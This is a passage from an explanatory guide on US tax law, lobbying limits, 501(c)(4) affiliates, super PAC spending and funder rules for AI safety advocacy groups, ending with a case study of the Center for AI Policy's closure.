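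Two smaller exceptions may also help. A charity can discuss broad problems, such as unemployment caused by AI, with legislators or the public while a bill on the subject is pending, if it does not address the merits of a specific proposal or ask people to contact legislators. It can also contact legislators about a bill that might affect its own existence, powers and duties, tax exemption or the deductibility of gifts to it, without this counting as direct lobbying. A bill on AI developers would not normally fall under this second exception, however much the charity cared about it.

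### Six common outputs

The comparison below assumes that the group has chosen the expenditure test.

| Output | Not lobbying if | Lobbying if |
|---|---|---|
| Risk report | It covers the evidence fairly, reaches a broad audience and does not ask readers to contact legislators | It tells readers to write to their senators (grassroots) |
| Model bill | A committee asked for the draft in writing, or the group only publishes it, with no call to act | The group sends it to legislators as its own proposal (direct) or asks the public to press for it (grassroots) |
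| Briefing for legislators' staff | It explains test results or risks without a view on a specific proposal | It urges them to support the disclosure bill (direct) |
| Open letter | It asks AI companies to change their practices, or raises concerns about AI in general | It asks Congress to pass the bill (direct) or invites the public to sign a petition to Congress (grassroots) |
| Testimony to a committee | The committee asked for it in writing | The group offers it unasked and takes a side on a bill (direct) |
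| Comment on an agency's proposed rule | It concerns only the rule | It turns into a request for legislation |

A model bill is the hardest of these to keep outside the limit because it is a specific proposal that the group supports. The group can safely start by publishing it on a website, but the bill does little good unless someone takes it to a legislature.

The nonpartisan analysis exception covers meetings as well as publications, so a charity can present a balanced report to legislators' staff even if the report concludes in favor of a bill. If the meeting then moves on to how the legislator should vote, that part is probably lobbying. A cautious charity would keep notes of what its own staff said and for how long.

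### The ban on election work

Unlike the limit on lobbying, the ban on supporting or opposing candidates is absolute. The group may praise the disclosure bill in its newsletter, but it may not tell readers to re-elect the bill's sponsor. It may run a nonpartisan voter registration drive.

The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Litigation Highlights Debate About IRS Enforcement of Prohibition on Political Campaign* (2026) explains why the courts have upheld such limits. In 1983 the Supreme Court rejected a free speech challenge to the lobbying limit, reasoning that Congress had merely declined to subsidize charities' lobbying through the tax system, not stopped them from speaking. The Court has never ruled on a First Amendment challenge to the election ban, often called the Johnson Amendment. The IRS enforces the ban lightly, having investigated 205 charities for alleged campaign activity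 in fiscal years 2010 through 2017, or about 26 a year.

The ban has been in dispute since August 2024, when two churches and two religious nonprofits sued the IRS over it. In 2025 the government joined them in asking a federal court in Texas to approve a settlement that would have stopped the IRS from enforcing the ban against the two churches. The government argued that the ban, properly interpreted, does not cover what a house of worship tells its congregation through its usual channels in connection with religious services.

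The court dismissed the case on March 31, 2026. It held that federal law bars suits to restrain the collection of taxes and that the parties could not avoid that bar by agreement, according to KPMG's *Federal court rejects deal that would allow churches to engage in political* (2026). It did not decide whether the ban is constitutional. *Battle over Johnson Amendment continues in court* (Brumley, 2026) reported that both sides appealed. On September 21, the Justice Department asked for the decision to be reversed by the appeals court, which had not ruled by October 1.

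This does not permit an AI safety charity to endorse candidates. Greenberg Traurig's *IRS announces churches and other houses of worship may endorse political candidates* says that secular charities and advocacy organizations remain under the full ban. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury and IRS to Provide Guidance to Religious Organizations* announces guidance only for religious groups. Nonprofit Law Blog's *Treasury and IRS 2026-2027 Priority Guidance Plan* (2026) lists guidance on the ban among the projects planned for the year to September 2027. A court could strike down the ban for every charity, as the plaintiffs originally wanted, but until then a secular group that endorses a candidate risks its tax exemption.

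### Why many charities stay below the limit

Charities can lobby, though people often say they cannot, and they could do so even without the expenditure test. Some AI safety groups that mainly do advocacy are charities, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the campaign group PauseAI US.

Many charities do not know that they may lobby. The Conversation's *Nonprofits may engage in advocacy and limited lobbying but few do so* reports a survey in which only 32% of charities knew that they could support or oppose legislation, down from 73% in 2000. Only 25% had ever lobbied, compared with 74% in the earlier survey. In The Conversation's *Charities are allowed to do some lobbying but many do none*, the researchers attribute the decline partly to misunderstanding of the rules.

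The decline may be smaller than those figures suggest. Geller and Salamon (2007) compared the 2000 survey with charities' tax returns, which showed far less lobbying. Between 1989 and 1998, only 1.2% to 1.7% of the organizations that filed the main annual return reported any lobbying expenditure, and those that did spent an average of 1.2% of their budgets on it. Reported spending was therefore already tiny in the 1990s, when far more charities apparently knew they could lobby. The 2000 survey also counted lobbying on any "policy pronouncement", which is much broader than the tax definition.

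Ignorance is only part of the explanation. A charity that has not filed Form 5768 has to guess what "substantial" means, and a cautious board will guess low. Researchers writing in The Conversation say penalties for excessive lobbying are extremely rare but frighten other charities when they happen. Recording staff time is a nuisance, and states may add their own requirements. Massachusetts, for instance, requires nonprofit employees who lobby to register and pay a fee. Some funders also dislike lobbying or face limits of their own.

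AI safety charities have a further reason to report small amounts, because much of their work falls outside the definition of lobbying. An evaluator could publish risk reports, answer committees' written requests, comment on every proposed federal rule about AI and persuade developers to change their testing without spending anything that counts as lobbying. Anyone can look up a charity's lobbying on Schedule C of its annual return, but a low figure is poor evidence that the charity has little influence on policy.

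The expenditure test has little downside for the example group. The group should file Form 5768 before it starts work on the bill, spend most of the $350,000 on direct lobbying, and keep a separate total of what it spends on anything that asks the public to act. If it expects to need much more than that year after year, or wants to support candidates, it will need a separate organization.

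## Adding a separate organization for lobbying and elections

A charity that regularly needs to lobby more than the expenditure test allows can set up a social welfare organization under section 501(c)(4) to pay for the extra lobbying. Raising money for this affiliate is harder because donors can't deduct their gifts, and if it regularly takes in more than $100,000 a year, its appeals must say that gifts aren't deductible.

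### What a social welfare organization may do

A social welfare organization must work primarily for the good of the community, not for its own members or a private interest. Lobbying for an AI disclosure law can meet that requirement by itself, but supporting or opposing candidates does not count toward it.

Election work therefore has to stay secondary, but the Treasury regulations don't define "primarily" as a percentage. Many lawyers accept election work that takes up just under half of an organization's spending, while cautious ones stop at 40%. The lower figure comes from 2013, when the IRS offered faster approval to groups with delayed applications if they kept election work to 40% of their spending and of their time. The IRS proposed clearer rules that year but never finished them, and Congress has since used spending bills to block new ones. Under the 40% limit, an organization that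 spends $600,000 a year on lobbying and nothing on other programs could spend another $400,000 on elections.

Election spending can also trigger a tax on the smaller of the amount spent and the organization's net investment income. A young group with little savings would owe almost nothing.

### Federal lobbying registration

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 applies to both charities and social welfare organizations. It makes some lobbying public but doesn't limit it. An organization that lobbies with its own staff must register with the Senate and the House if it expects to spend more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter and has at least one employee who counts as a lobbyist. A lobbyist is someone who makes more than one lobbying contact and spends at least 20% of their working time on lobbying over three months. A researcher who spends one day a week on the disclosure bill and meets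 two Senate aides would count as a lobbyist.

A registered organization reports every quarter which bills it lobbied on, which chambers and agencies it contacted, who did the lobbying, and roughly how much it spent. Anyone can search the reports on the Senate's website.

The totals are hard to compare between groups because a charity that has chosen the expenditure test may report its lobbying under the tax definition instead of the Act's. The Act's definition covers contacts with senior executive branch officials, which tax law often doesn't count, but it leaves out grassroots and state lobbying, which the tax definition includes.

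### Running a charity and its affiliate

When the Supreme Court upheld the limit on charities' lobbying in 1983, it noted that charities could lobby more through affiliates. It understood the IRS to require only separate incorporation and records good enough to show that deductible gifts do not pay for the lobbying. Most of the practical arrangements follow from the record-keeping requirement.

Each organization needs its own board, minutes, bank account and tax return. The same people may sit on both boards, but a few independent directors on each make it easier to show that the charity does not simply act through its affiliate. Fundraising appeals must make clear which organization will receive the money.

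The charity and its lobbying affiliate usually share staff and an office. The charity often employs everyone, staff record their hours by organization, and the affiliate reimburses the charity under a written agreement. If a policy director costs $200,000 a year, including overheads, and spends 60% of the year lobbying for the affiliate, the affiliate owes the charity $120,000, or $10,000 a month. It should pay on time, since a long-unpaid bill is in effect an interest-free loan from the charity. It must also pay its share of rent, software and mailing lists, because otherwise tax-deductible gifts to the charity would cover part of the cost of lobbying.

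The charity may make grants to the affiliate, but they can quickly use up its lobbying limit. Treasury regulations treat an unrestricted grant to a lobbying group outside section 501(c)(3) as lobbying by the charity. The grant counts first as grassroots lobbying, up to the amount the recipient spends on grassroots lobbying. If the affiliate spends $150,000 on petitions and the charity gives it an unrestricted $100,000 grant, the whole grant counts as grassroots lobbying, which would put the example group over the limit. A grant restricted to a specific charitable project, such as a published study, avoids this problem. No grant from the charity may pay for election work.

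Founders cannot get around the limit by creating a second charity instead. Under the expenditure test, two charities share a single limit if one's board can control what the other does about legislation.

### Spending $600,000 a year

As a charity, the example group could spend $600,000 on lobbying in a single year, $250,000 over its limit, but it would lose its exemption if it did so four years in a row.

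If the group's combined budget stays at $4 million, every dollar moved to an affiliate lowers the charity's limit by five cents, so the affiliate has to pay for slightly more than the $250,000 excess.

| Arrangement | Charity's lobbying | Charity's limit | Affiliate's lobbying | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charity alone | $600,000 | $350,000 | None | Annual tax, then loss of exemption |
| Smallest possible affiliate | $336,842 | $336,842 | $263,158 | No tax, but no margin for error |
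| Even split | $300,000 | $335,000 | $300,000 | No tax, with $35,000 to spare |
| Affiliate does everything | None | $320,000 | $600,000 | No tax, with the charity's limit in reserve |

The cost of each option depends on how much tax the donors save by giving to charity. If they save 35 cents on every dollar, moving all $600,000 to the affiliate would cost them $210,000 in tax savings, and the even split would cost them half that. The affiliate also needs its own accounts, insurance and legal advice, and the table leaves out those costs.

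The even split probably suits the group best. The charity can use its share for meetings with legislators' staff, and the affiliate can run the public campaign, on which the charity may spend no more than $83,750. At an average cost of $200,000 per employee, the $600,000 would pay for six people who each spend half their time on the bill. The group should wait to set up the affiliate until it has donors who will give without a tax deduction. The Center for AI Policy, a 501(c)(4) that pressed Congress for AI safety laws, closed in 2025 after its funding ran out.

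### Three advocacy groups

The Center for AI Safety and its Action Fund are the standard example of this pairing in AI safety. The Center, led by Dan Hendrycks, is a research charity in San Francisco. The CAIS Action Fund is a 501(c)(4) whose priorities include American chip manufacturing and preventing the malicious use of AI. CAIS Action Fund's *Action Fund Team* lists Varun Krovi, a former congressional chief of staff, as its executive director. In 2024 the Action Fund co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest AI models, which the governor vetoed. Sponsoring a bill in California is lobbying, because it means promoting the bill from outside the legislature and often helping to write it.

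The charity can still write about politics, because reporting election results does not break the ban on election work. A week after the 2026 midterm elections, the Center's newsletter published *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), an article on how supporters of regulation had fared.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a 501(c)(4) in Washington, put advocacy first. Its sister charity, the Center for Responsible Innovation, handles research and education. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who led Americans for Responsible Innovation, later co-founded Public First Action, which works on elections as well. Encode began in 2020 as a youth-led volunteer movement and co-sponsored SB 1047 with the Action Fund. Much of Encode's best-known work has been in state legislatures, which have their own registration rules, so the Senate's database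 is a poor guide to its influence.

### From lobbying to super PACs

A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. It can accept money from people, companies and social welfare organizations, but not from charities or federal contractors. It must give the Federal Election Commission (FEC) the name of anyone who contributes more than $200 in a year.

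A social welfare organization that gives to a super PAC counts the gift as election work. The super PAC lists the organization as the donor. The organization's tax return leaves out its own donors' names, and usually nobody has to reveal them. If the example group's affiliate gave $100,000 to a super PAC, voters would see only the affiliate's name.

Disclosure can also come too late for voters. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to the Public First super PAC in May 2026. The donation became public in a mid-July filing, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026). By then the New York primary, the most expensive contest of the year for AI groups, was over.

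### The two networks in the 2026 midterms

Public First Action is a 501(c)(4) that supports AI safeguards. Carson founded it with Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* names three super PACs tied to it: Jobs and Democracy, which supports Democrats; Defending Our Values, which supports Republicans; and the bipartisan Public First. The group had raised more than $80 million by the end of June.

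Anthropic, its largest known donor, gave $20 million in February and another $20 million in July, and neither gift may be used to influence the election of any candidate for federal, state or local office (Anthropic, 2026). That restriction doesn't apply to donations the company's staff make with their own money. Citation Needed's *Public First*, a page in an online tracker of political spending, listed almost $3.2 million in personal gifts from Amodei and five colleagues to the network's super PACs.

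The restriction keeps Anthropic's money out of campaign ads but probably does little to reduce the network's election budget. Public First Action can use Anthropic's gifts for public education and save other donors' money for elections. The gifts may also raise the legal limit on its election spending. Spending $40 million on education and policy would count as social welfare, so under the looser test, which allows just under half of total spending to go to elections, the organization could spend nearly another $40 million on them.

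By April 2026, Public First Action had transferred at least $5.5 million to its super PACs. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* concluded that this money came from donors the public cannot identify, since Anthropic's gift could not be part of it. The transfers in Citation Needed's tracker total $8.55 million, including a $3 million payment in mid-April.

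Leading the Future, by contrast, has a super PAC at the top. It supports light regulation and a single federal rulebook that overrides state AI laws. NOTUS reported that the super PAC raised $50.3 million in 2025, half of it from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. It raised another $25 million in the first quarter of 2026, all from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Leading the Future runs one super PAC for each party, Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans. It also funds Build American AI, a 501(c)(4) that advocates industry-friendly federal rules and does not name its donors.

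The totals these groups announce can be misleading. Leading the Future said in April that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, found in mid-October that the network's super PACs had spent $28.4 million and had a little over $20 million left. Build American AI and running costs may account for part of the remaining $90 million or so, and some of it may have been promised rather than received. For example, Stan (2026) reported in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* that Brockman had told staff he had no plans to give a second $25 million.

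### What the money bought

*A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026) counted $79 million of spending by AI super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats, and $50.2 million of that spending helped Democrats. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) used a different tracker and put the total at $72.3 million as of November 6. Groups favoring regulation spent $44.4 million of that, and groups favoring lighter regulation spent $27.9 million. Neither total includes the reports due on December 3, which cover the last days of the campaign and the weeks after it.

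Much of the money went to the Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, where Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's AI safety law, was running. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Leading the Future defeated Bores without gaining an ally, since Lasher shared much of his position. Public First spent the equivalent of almost four years of the example group's budget on a candidate who lost.

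Both networks were less active in the general election. Shortly before the vote, Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future's largest expenditure in a competitive race was $4.8 million to support the Republican Darline Graham, who lost South Carolina's Senate contest.

Public First's results were mixed too. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that the group spent $600,000 opposing a Colorado Republican who lost his seat, but also $960,000 in an Alabama primary supporting a Republican who lost in November. Two newer groups that want stricter rules, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, did better. All 11 candidates they opposed lost.

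Those win rates are weak evidence of what the money achieved. Democrats won by wide margins across the country, so spending against Republicans would have looked successful even if the ads had changed no votes. Super PACs can also raise their win rates by backing candidates who are sure to win. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) gives the example of the crypto industry's main network, which won all 74 races where its candidate was the favorite and 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

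The ads often had little to do with AI. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, analyzed more than 300 online video campaigns. One ad, from Think Big, praised a Utah Democrat for fighting "against MAGA", while another called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". A vote for either man would be weak evidence of the voter's views on AI.

Analysts doubt that AI decided many seats in Congress. In one poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote, but Hiscott and Hendrycks note that more people cited other issues, such as the cost of living. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, also thinks AI decided votes only in some local races and ballot measures, but considers strong AI legislation much more likely under the new Congress. If so, safety groups gained more from the Democratic victory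 than from their own spending. For the example group, lobbying the new Congress looks like a better use of $600,000 than paying for a small share of an ad campaign.

### Undisclosed donors and the demand for transparency

Public First Action lists accountability and transparency as its top AI policy issue but keeps most of its donors secret, which Transformer called ironic. Transformer argued that a social welfare organization has little need to name its donors if it only educates the public. Once it funds super PACs, however, Transformer considers secrecy a problem because voters cannot find out who is paying to persuade them. At the time, Public First Action was the only AI-related 501(c)(4) Transformer had found that gave money to super PACs.

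The group declined to discuss its donors. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley who gave $500,000 to one of its super PACs, told Transformer that using a 501(c)(4) in this way "seems pretty standard". He is right, and Transformer also described the practice as not uncommon in Washington. But common practice does not explain why these donors need anonymity, since Cohen and several Anthropic employees gave openly.

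A better defense is that safety disclosures from AI developers help the public judge whether a model is dangerous, while campaign disclosures help expose corruption. A group can consistently care more about the first. But it still has to persuade legislators that the public deserves to see what powerful organizations would rather keep private, and its opponents can object that it keeps its own donor list private.

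Leading the Future is only somewhat more transparent about its donors. Its super PAC names them, but Build American AI does not. The AI company Perplexity cannot give to super PACs because it is a government contractor, but it gave $100,000 through a separate entity called Perplex AI. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarizes The Intercept's finding that the network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog alleges that this broke the FEC's disclosure rules.

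Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) criticizes both camps. It counts more than $180 million in gifts from AI companies (including Anthropic), executives and investors to super PACs and to nonprofits that do not name their donors. It calls for stronger disclosure rules and, eventually, an end to unlimited election spending by companies and the very rich.

The law already lets a social welfare organization publish the names of donors who agree to it. An affiliate campaigning for a disclosure law could accept money for election work only from people willing to be named. It would lose some gifts, but it would follow the principle it wants Congress to apply to AI developers.

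## Which funders can pay for which work

A private foundation can fund an AI safety charity's research. Its grants can also support some of the charity's lobbying, as long as the foundation doesn't earmark them for that purpose. It can't fund a social welfare organization's lobbying. Individuals can fund all of this work, but their gifts to a social welfare organization aren't tax-deductible.

### Private foundations

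Private foundations have no lobbying allowance under federal law. The IRS treats anything a foundation spends on influencing legislation as a taxable expenditure. According to the IRS, the foundation first owes 20% of the amount, and another 100% if it doesn't correct the expenditure in time. A manager who knowingly approves the spending may owe 5%, up to $10,000.

A grant earmarked for lobbying counts as the foundation's own lobbying, because otherwise a foundation could avoid these taxes by paying a charity to lobby on its behalf. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Propaganda influencing legislation* (2012), a foundation earmarks a grant if it has an oral or written agreement with the charity that the money will go to specific purposes. In one of the regulation's examples, a foundation tells a charity to spend $20,000 of a grant on hiring a particular person to lobby, and that $20,000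 is taxable.

A foundation has two ways to fund a charity that lobbies without earmarking the money for lobbying. The simpler is a general support grant, which the charity may spend on anything within its mission. The IRS's *General support grants to public charities* gives the example of a charity that tells a foundation it lobbies on mental health laws. The foundation owes no tax even if the charity later spends the grant on that lobbying. A foundation could therefore give the example group $1 million in general support, and the group could spend some of it on lobbying on the disclosure bill, up to its own $350,000 limit. If the group lobbied so much that it lost its exemption, the foundation would normally still be safe, unless it controlled the group or already knew that the IRS had told the group it was losing its exemption.

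The second way is a grant for a specific project. The IRS's *Specific project grants* says a foundation may give as much as the project's budget for work other than lobbying. Suppose the group plans a $500,000 project to test models and promote the disclosure law, with $60,000 set aside for lobbying. One foundation could give it as much as $440,000 that year. If the foundation gave the full $500,000, the extra $60,000 would be a taxable expenditure, with a first tax of $12,000.

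The group has to find the other $60,000 elsewhere, but another foundation may provide it. Alliance for Justice's *The Project Grant Rule* (2023) reprints a 2004 letter in which the IRS said that a foundation need not consider a project's other sources of money. Since the cap applies to each foundation separately, two foundations could together fund the whole project, including its lobbying, without either owing tax.

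The foundation may rely on the group's budget unless it has reason to doubt the figures. In another of the regulation's examples, a charity budgets half of a $100,000 project for lobbying but spends $90,000 on lobbying in the first year. The foundation's first payment of $40,000 is not taxable. The foundation then learns about the extra lobbying but pays another $40,000. The charity spends $90,000 on lobbying again, and $30,000 of the second payment is taxable.

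Many foundations go further than the law requires and forbid any lobbying with their project grants, which Alliance for Justice calls overly restrictive. According to the 2004 letter, a foundation has to include such a ban only if the money is going to an organization that isn't a public charity. A founder who finds the clause in a draft agreement can ask whether the foundation would use the project budget rule instead, since its lawyers may have copied the clause from an older agreement.

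Foundations can also earmark money for nonpartisan analysis, such as a balanced report on AI risk, because it doesn't count as lobbying.

### Foundation grants to social welfare organizations

A foundation's grant to a 501(c)(4) is a taxable expenditure unless the foundation supervises it closely, which the tax code calls expenditure responsibility. The IRS's *IRC Section 4945(h)* sets out the steps:

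1. The foundation looks into the organization's history, managers and practices before making the grant.
2. An officer of the organization signs an agreement to repay any money it doesn't spend on the grant's purpose, keep records that the foundation can inspect, and report every year on the spending.
3. The organization also promises not to use the money for lobbying, elections or voter registration drives.
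4. The foundation reports the grant in detail on its own tax return.

Paperwork mistakes can be expensive. The IRS once ruled that a grant was taxable because the foundation had left it off its original return, even though the foundation later filed a corrected one.

The third step matters most to an AI safety group. A foundation could pay the group's lobbying affiliate to publish a study of disclosure laws abroad, but not to campaign for a disclosure law at home. The foundation has little reason to fund the affiliate, since it could fund the same study at the charity without the extra supervision.

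### Public charities and donor-advised funds

Public charities that make grants have more freedom than private foundations because they can lobby within limits. According to Alliance for Justice, a charity that uses the expenditure test doesn't have to count its grants to other charities as lobbying if it follows the same rules for general support and project grants as a foundation.

When a charity makes an unrestricted grant to a 501(c)(4) that lobbies, the grant generally counts toward the charity's own lobbying limit. A charity that spends $10 million a year may spend up to $650,000 on lobbying, including up to $162,500 on grassroots lobbying. An unrestricted grant of $400,000 to a lobbying group would use more than 60% of the overall limit, and it could exceed the grassroots limit if the recipient spent heavily on public campaigns.

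Manifund, a charity whose website lets donors fund individual projects, faced this constraint in 2025. The Center for AI Policy, a 501(c)(4), was trying to raise between $50,000 and $400,000 on the site. Manifund was willing to commit at least $50,000 of its budget for such groups if donors gave that much, but it wasn't sure it could pass on the full $400,000.

Some of the demand for Manifund's help came from donors with money in donor-advised funds. These donors have already taken their deduction, so the law restricts where the money can go. A fund can give freely to a public charity. It can give to a 501(c)(4) only for a charitable purpose, and it must supervise the grant as a foundation would. In November 2023, the Treasury Department and the IRS proposed regulations under which lobbying by an organization that isn't a charity would not count as a charitable purpose. The charity holding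 the fund would owe a 20% tax on a grant for such lobbying. According to the Council on Foundations' *Taxes on Taxable Distributions from Donor Advised Funds under Section 4966*, the regulations were still not final in May 2026.

The proposal would also treat a planned series of payments through intermediaries as a single payment. If it became final, a donor who arranged for a fund to pay a lobbying group through Manifund might trigger the tax they were trying to avoid. A donor who wants to support lobbying should keep some money outside the fund.

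### Governments and investors

Government grants can pay for testing. The group can't spend federal grant money on lobbying, but it may lobby with other money. If it expects federal grants, it should run its testing at the charity, because a 501(c)(4) that lobbies can't receive them.

Investors can put money only into a company, and they expect a return. They might back a business that sells model testing, which could well gain customers from a disclosure law, but they have no obvious reason to fund published research that anyone can use for free. According to Taft's *Charitable Giving After the OBBBA*, a company that gives to charity instead of investing can deduct only the amount it gives beyond 1% of its income.

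The table compares what each funder can support. Elections are only open to the affiliate.

| Funder | Testing and research | Lobbying by the charity | Lobbying by the affiliate | Elections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private foundation | Yes | Through general support or the project rule | No | No |
| Public charity | Yes | Yes | Yes, within its own lobbying limit | No |
| Donor-advised fund | Yes | Through a general grant to the charity | Doubtful, and taxable under the proposed rule | No |
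| 501(c)(4) funder | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if not its primary activity |
| Individual | Yes, deductible | Through a deductible general gift | Yes, not deductible | Yes, not deductible |
| US federal government | Yes | No | No | No |

Under the even split described earlier, the group's charity and its affiliate each spend $300,000 a year on lobbying. Foundations could cover the charity's share through general support. Only the affiliate's $300,000, or 7.5% of the combined budget, would have to come from individuals, a 501(c)(4) funder or a charity willing to use part of its own lobbying limit.

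### Why Open Philanthropy became an LLC

Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, separated from the charity evaluator GiveWell in June 2017. *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization* (Karnofsky, 2017) explains why the founders chose an LLC over a private foundation. Donors to a foundation could have deducted what they gave toward its running costs, but the staff would have had less freedom to spend time on opportunities outside the charitable sector. The team had already recommended an investment in Impossible Foods, which makes plant-based meat, and a gift to a 501(c)(4) for housing advocacy in Washington. Karnofsky could also imagine recommending donations to district attorney candidates who favored criminal justice reform.

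The LLC is less transparent than a nonprofit because it doesn't file public returns. Karnofsky said that the nonprofits making the grants would still file theirs, and that the team would keep publishing its reasoning.

The grants still go out through other entities, including Good Ventures and the Action Fund, which together can fund nearly anything. As of November 2025, Good Ventures had no employees and relied on Open Philanthropy's staff for recommendations, according to Open Philanthropy's *Governance*. Open Philanthropy Advisors, a public charity, held funds shared by several donors. Tuna chaired the boards of the LLC and the research nonprofit, and Moskovitz sat on both.

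Coefficient Giving's staff can support a lobbying group by recommending a grant from an entity that is allowed to make one. In August 2024 they recommended $3 million in general support for Americans for Responsible Innovation, a 501(c)(4). The tax code rarely stops Coefficient Giving from funding lobbying, so when the funder declines to, the reason is much more likely to be a judgment about the grant.

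### What a gift to a lobbying group costs

The foundation rules don't apply when an individual gives to a 501(c)(4), but the gift isn't deductible. A donor can compare it with a deductible gift by calculating what each costs after tax.

*Changes to Charitable Giving Under the One Big Beautiful Bill Act* (Kraschel and York, 2025) describes two changes to the charitable deduction that took effect in 2026. Donors can now deduct only giving above 0.5% of their adjusted gross income. Donors in the top tax bracket now save at most 35 cents for each dollar deducted, even though their tax rate is 37%, according to Kiplinger's *3 Major Changes to the 2026 Charitable Deduction*.

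Consider a donor with $5 million of income who gives $1 million in cash to a public charity:

- The floor is 0.5% of $5 million, or $25,000.
- The donor can deduct the other $975,000.
- At 35%, the deduction saves $341,250 in federal tax.
- The gift therefore costs the donor $658,750.

A $658,750 gift to a lobbying group would cost the donor as much as a $1 million gift to the charity. To be worth choosing, the lobbying group would have to do at least as much good with the smaller gift as the charity would with the larger one, or about 1.5 times as much per dollar. If the donor has already given $25,000 to other charities that year, those gifts use up the floor, and the lobbying gift of equal cost falls to $650,000. State income tax deductions reduce that amount further.

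For smaller gifts, the deduction may make no difference. Someone with $3 million of income can deduct only the part of their charitable giving above $15,000 a year. If their charitable gifts that year total $15,000, they save no federal income tax, so giving the money to a lobbying group would cost them the same.

A gift costs the donor less when it is made in shares that have risen in value, which matters to employees of AI companies. Suppose the $1 million gift is in listed shares that the donor acquired for almost nothing and has held for more than a year. Selling them would leave $762,000 after federal capital gains tax at the top rate of 23.8%. If the donor gives them to a public charity instead, they avoid that tax and still save $341,250 through the deduction, so they end up $420,750 worse off than if they had sold the shares and kept the money.

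The donor can also give shares to a 501(c)(4) without paying capital gains tax, but gets no deduction. For the same $420,750 cost, the donor could give the 501(c)(4) about $552,000 in shares. That is 55 cents for each dollar the charity would have received, compared with 66 cents when the donor gives cash. Gifts to campaigns do not avoid capital gains tax, as a reader's correction at Transformer pointed out, so a super PAC would get only about $421,000 for the same cost.

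Donors can also deduct only a limited share of their income each year. For gifts of appreciated property, Mitchell (2025) puts the limit at 30% of income for gifts to public charities and 20% for gifts to other charities, such as most private foundations. For the donor with $5 million of income, those limits are $1.5 million and $1 million.

### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy began in June 2023 with four volunteers who had no political experience. It later hired professional lobbyists and reached ten employees in January 2025. In under two years its staff held 406 meetings with congressional offices and organized 20 events. They also published a model bill that would have required private safety audits of the most advanced AI models and let a government office block their release.

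The Center's influence is hard to judge. It says three congressional offices accepted its edits to their draft bills, but it wouldn't name the offices because that would have broken their confidence. None of those bills passed. The Center also publicly endorsed about a dozen other bills.

In 2024, several donors wrote the Center six-figure checks after a half-hour call. In 2025 its funding fell by more than half. It asked eight funders for support, including Open Philanthropy and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, without success. By May it had about $150,000 left and was spending at least $133,000 a month. Its executive director appealed to the public for donations, warning that the Center would close within 30 days without more money. The appeal raised too little, and the Center closed later that year.

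The Center believed that about 40% of its work was suitable for a charity and had applied to the IRS to set one up. On its minimum budget of $1.6 million a year, that share would have come to $640,000. One donor had pledged money for the new charity but was waiting for IRS approval. If the founders had created the charity in 2023, foundations could have paid for the Center's reports and briefings while it looked for other money to pay the lobbyists.

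### Legal barriers or funders' judgment

Legal barriers made the Center's fundraising harder, but they can't explain why the fundraising collapsed. Money was plentiful in 2024 but not in 2025, and the Center was a 501(c)(4) in both years. Open Philanthropy could have funded the Center through its Action Fund, and other 501(c)(4)s, including Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation, received large grants.

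Caution about politics is a better explanation. Some funders told the Center that politics no longer seemed an effective way to make AI safer. Advocacy can also backfire, for example by turning AI safety into a partisan cause or helping to pass a bad law that Congress never repeals. Press coverage had linked AI safety advocates to their wealthy donors, so a funder could expect to share the blame for a grantee's mistakes. Moskovitz has written that he feels responsible for grantees, reputationally and otherwise, and has less energy, attention and political influence to spare than money. He objected when critics reduced this to a fear of bad publicity.

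The Center's director suspected that funders favored research because their staff came from it. He counted the equivalent of 19 researchers and 5 political advocates among the staff of five large AI safety funders. The count shows a real gap in experience, but it doesn't prove that the funders misjudged advocacy grants. It also depends on how he weighted partial experience, and he made it after four of the five funders had turned the Center down.

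Some people also had doubts about the Center itself. A former employee wrote after the closure that it had hired too fast, put some people in the wrong jobs and lacked technical expertise. Two of its founding members had left early. Some funders had heard from others that it was a poor use of money, although none gave the Center specific criticisms. A donor considering the appeal could reasonably worry that eight better-informed funders had declined for a reason they wouldn't make public. But if those funders were relying on one another's opinions, their refusals were not independent judgments.

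The doubts about the Center probably mattered most, and political caution probably raised the standard it had to meet. Those doubts fit both the sudden change in the Center's funding and the continued support for other lobbying groups. Outsiders can't be sure without knowing the funders' reasons.

Tax status doesn't seem to be the main obstacle to funding advocacy. One donor who follows the field said in 2026 that advocacy charities such as PauseAI US and Palisade were also short of money, with the possible exception of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Large funders seem to be avoiding advocacy about extreme risks, regardless of the organization's legal form.

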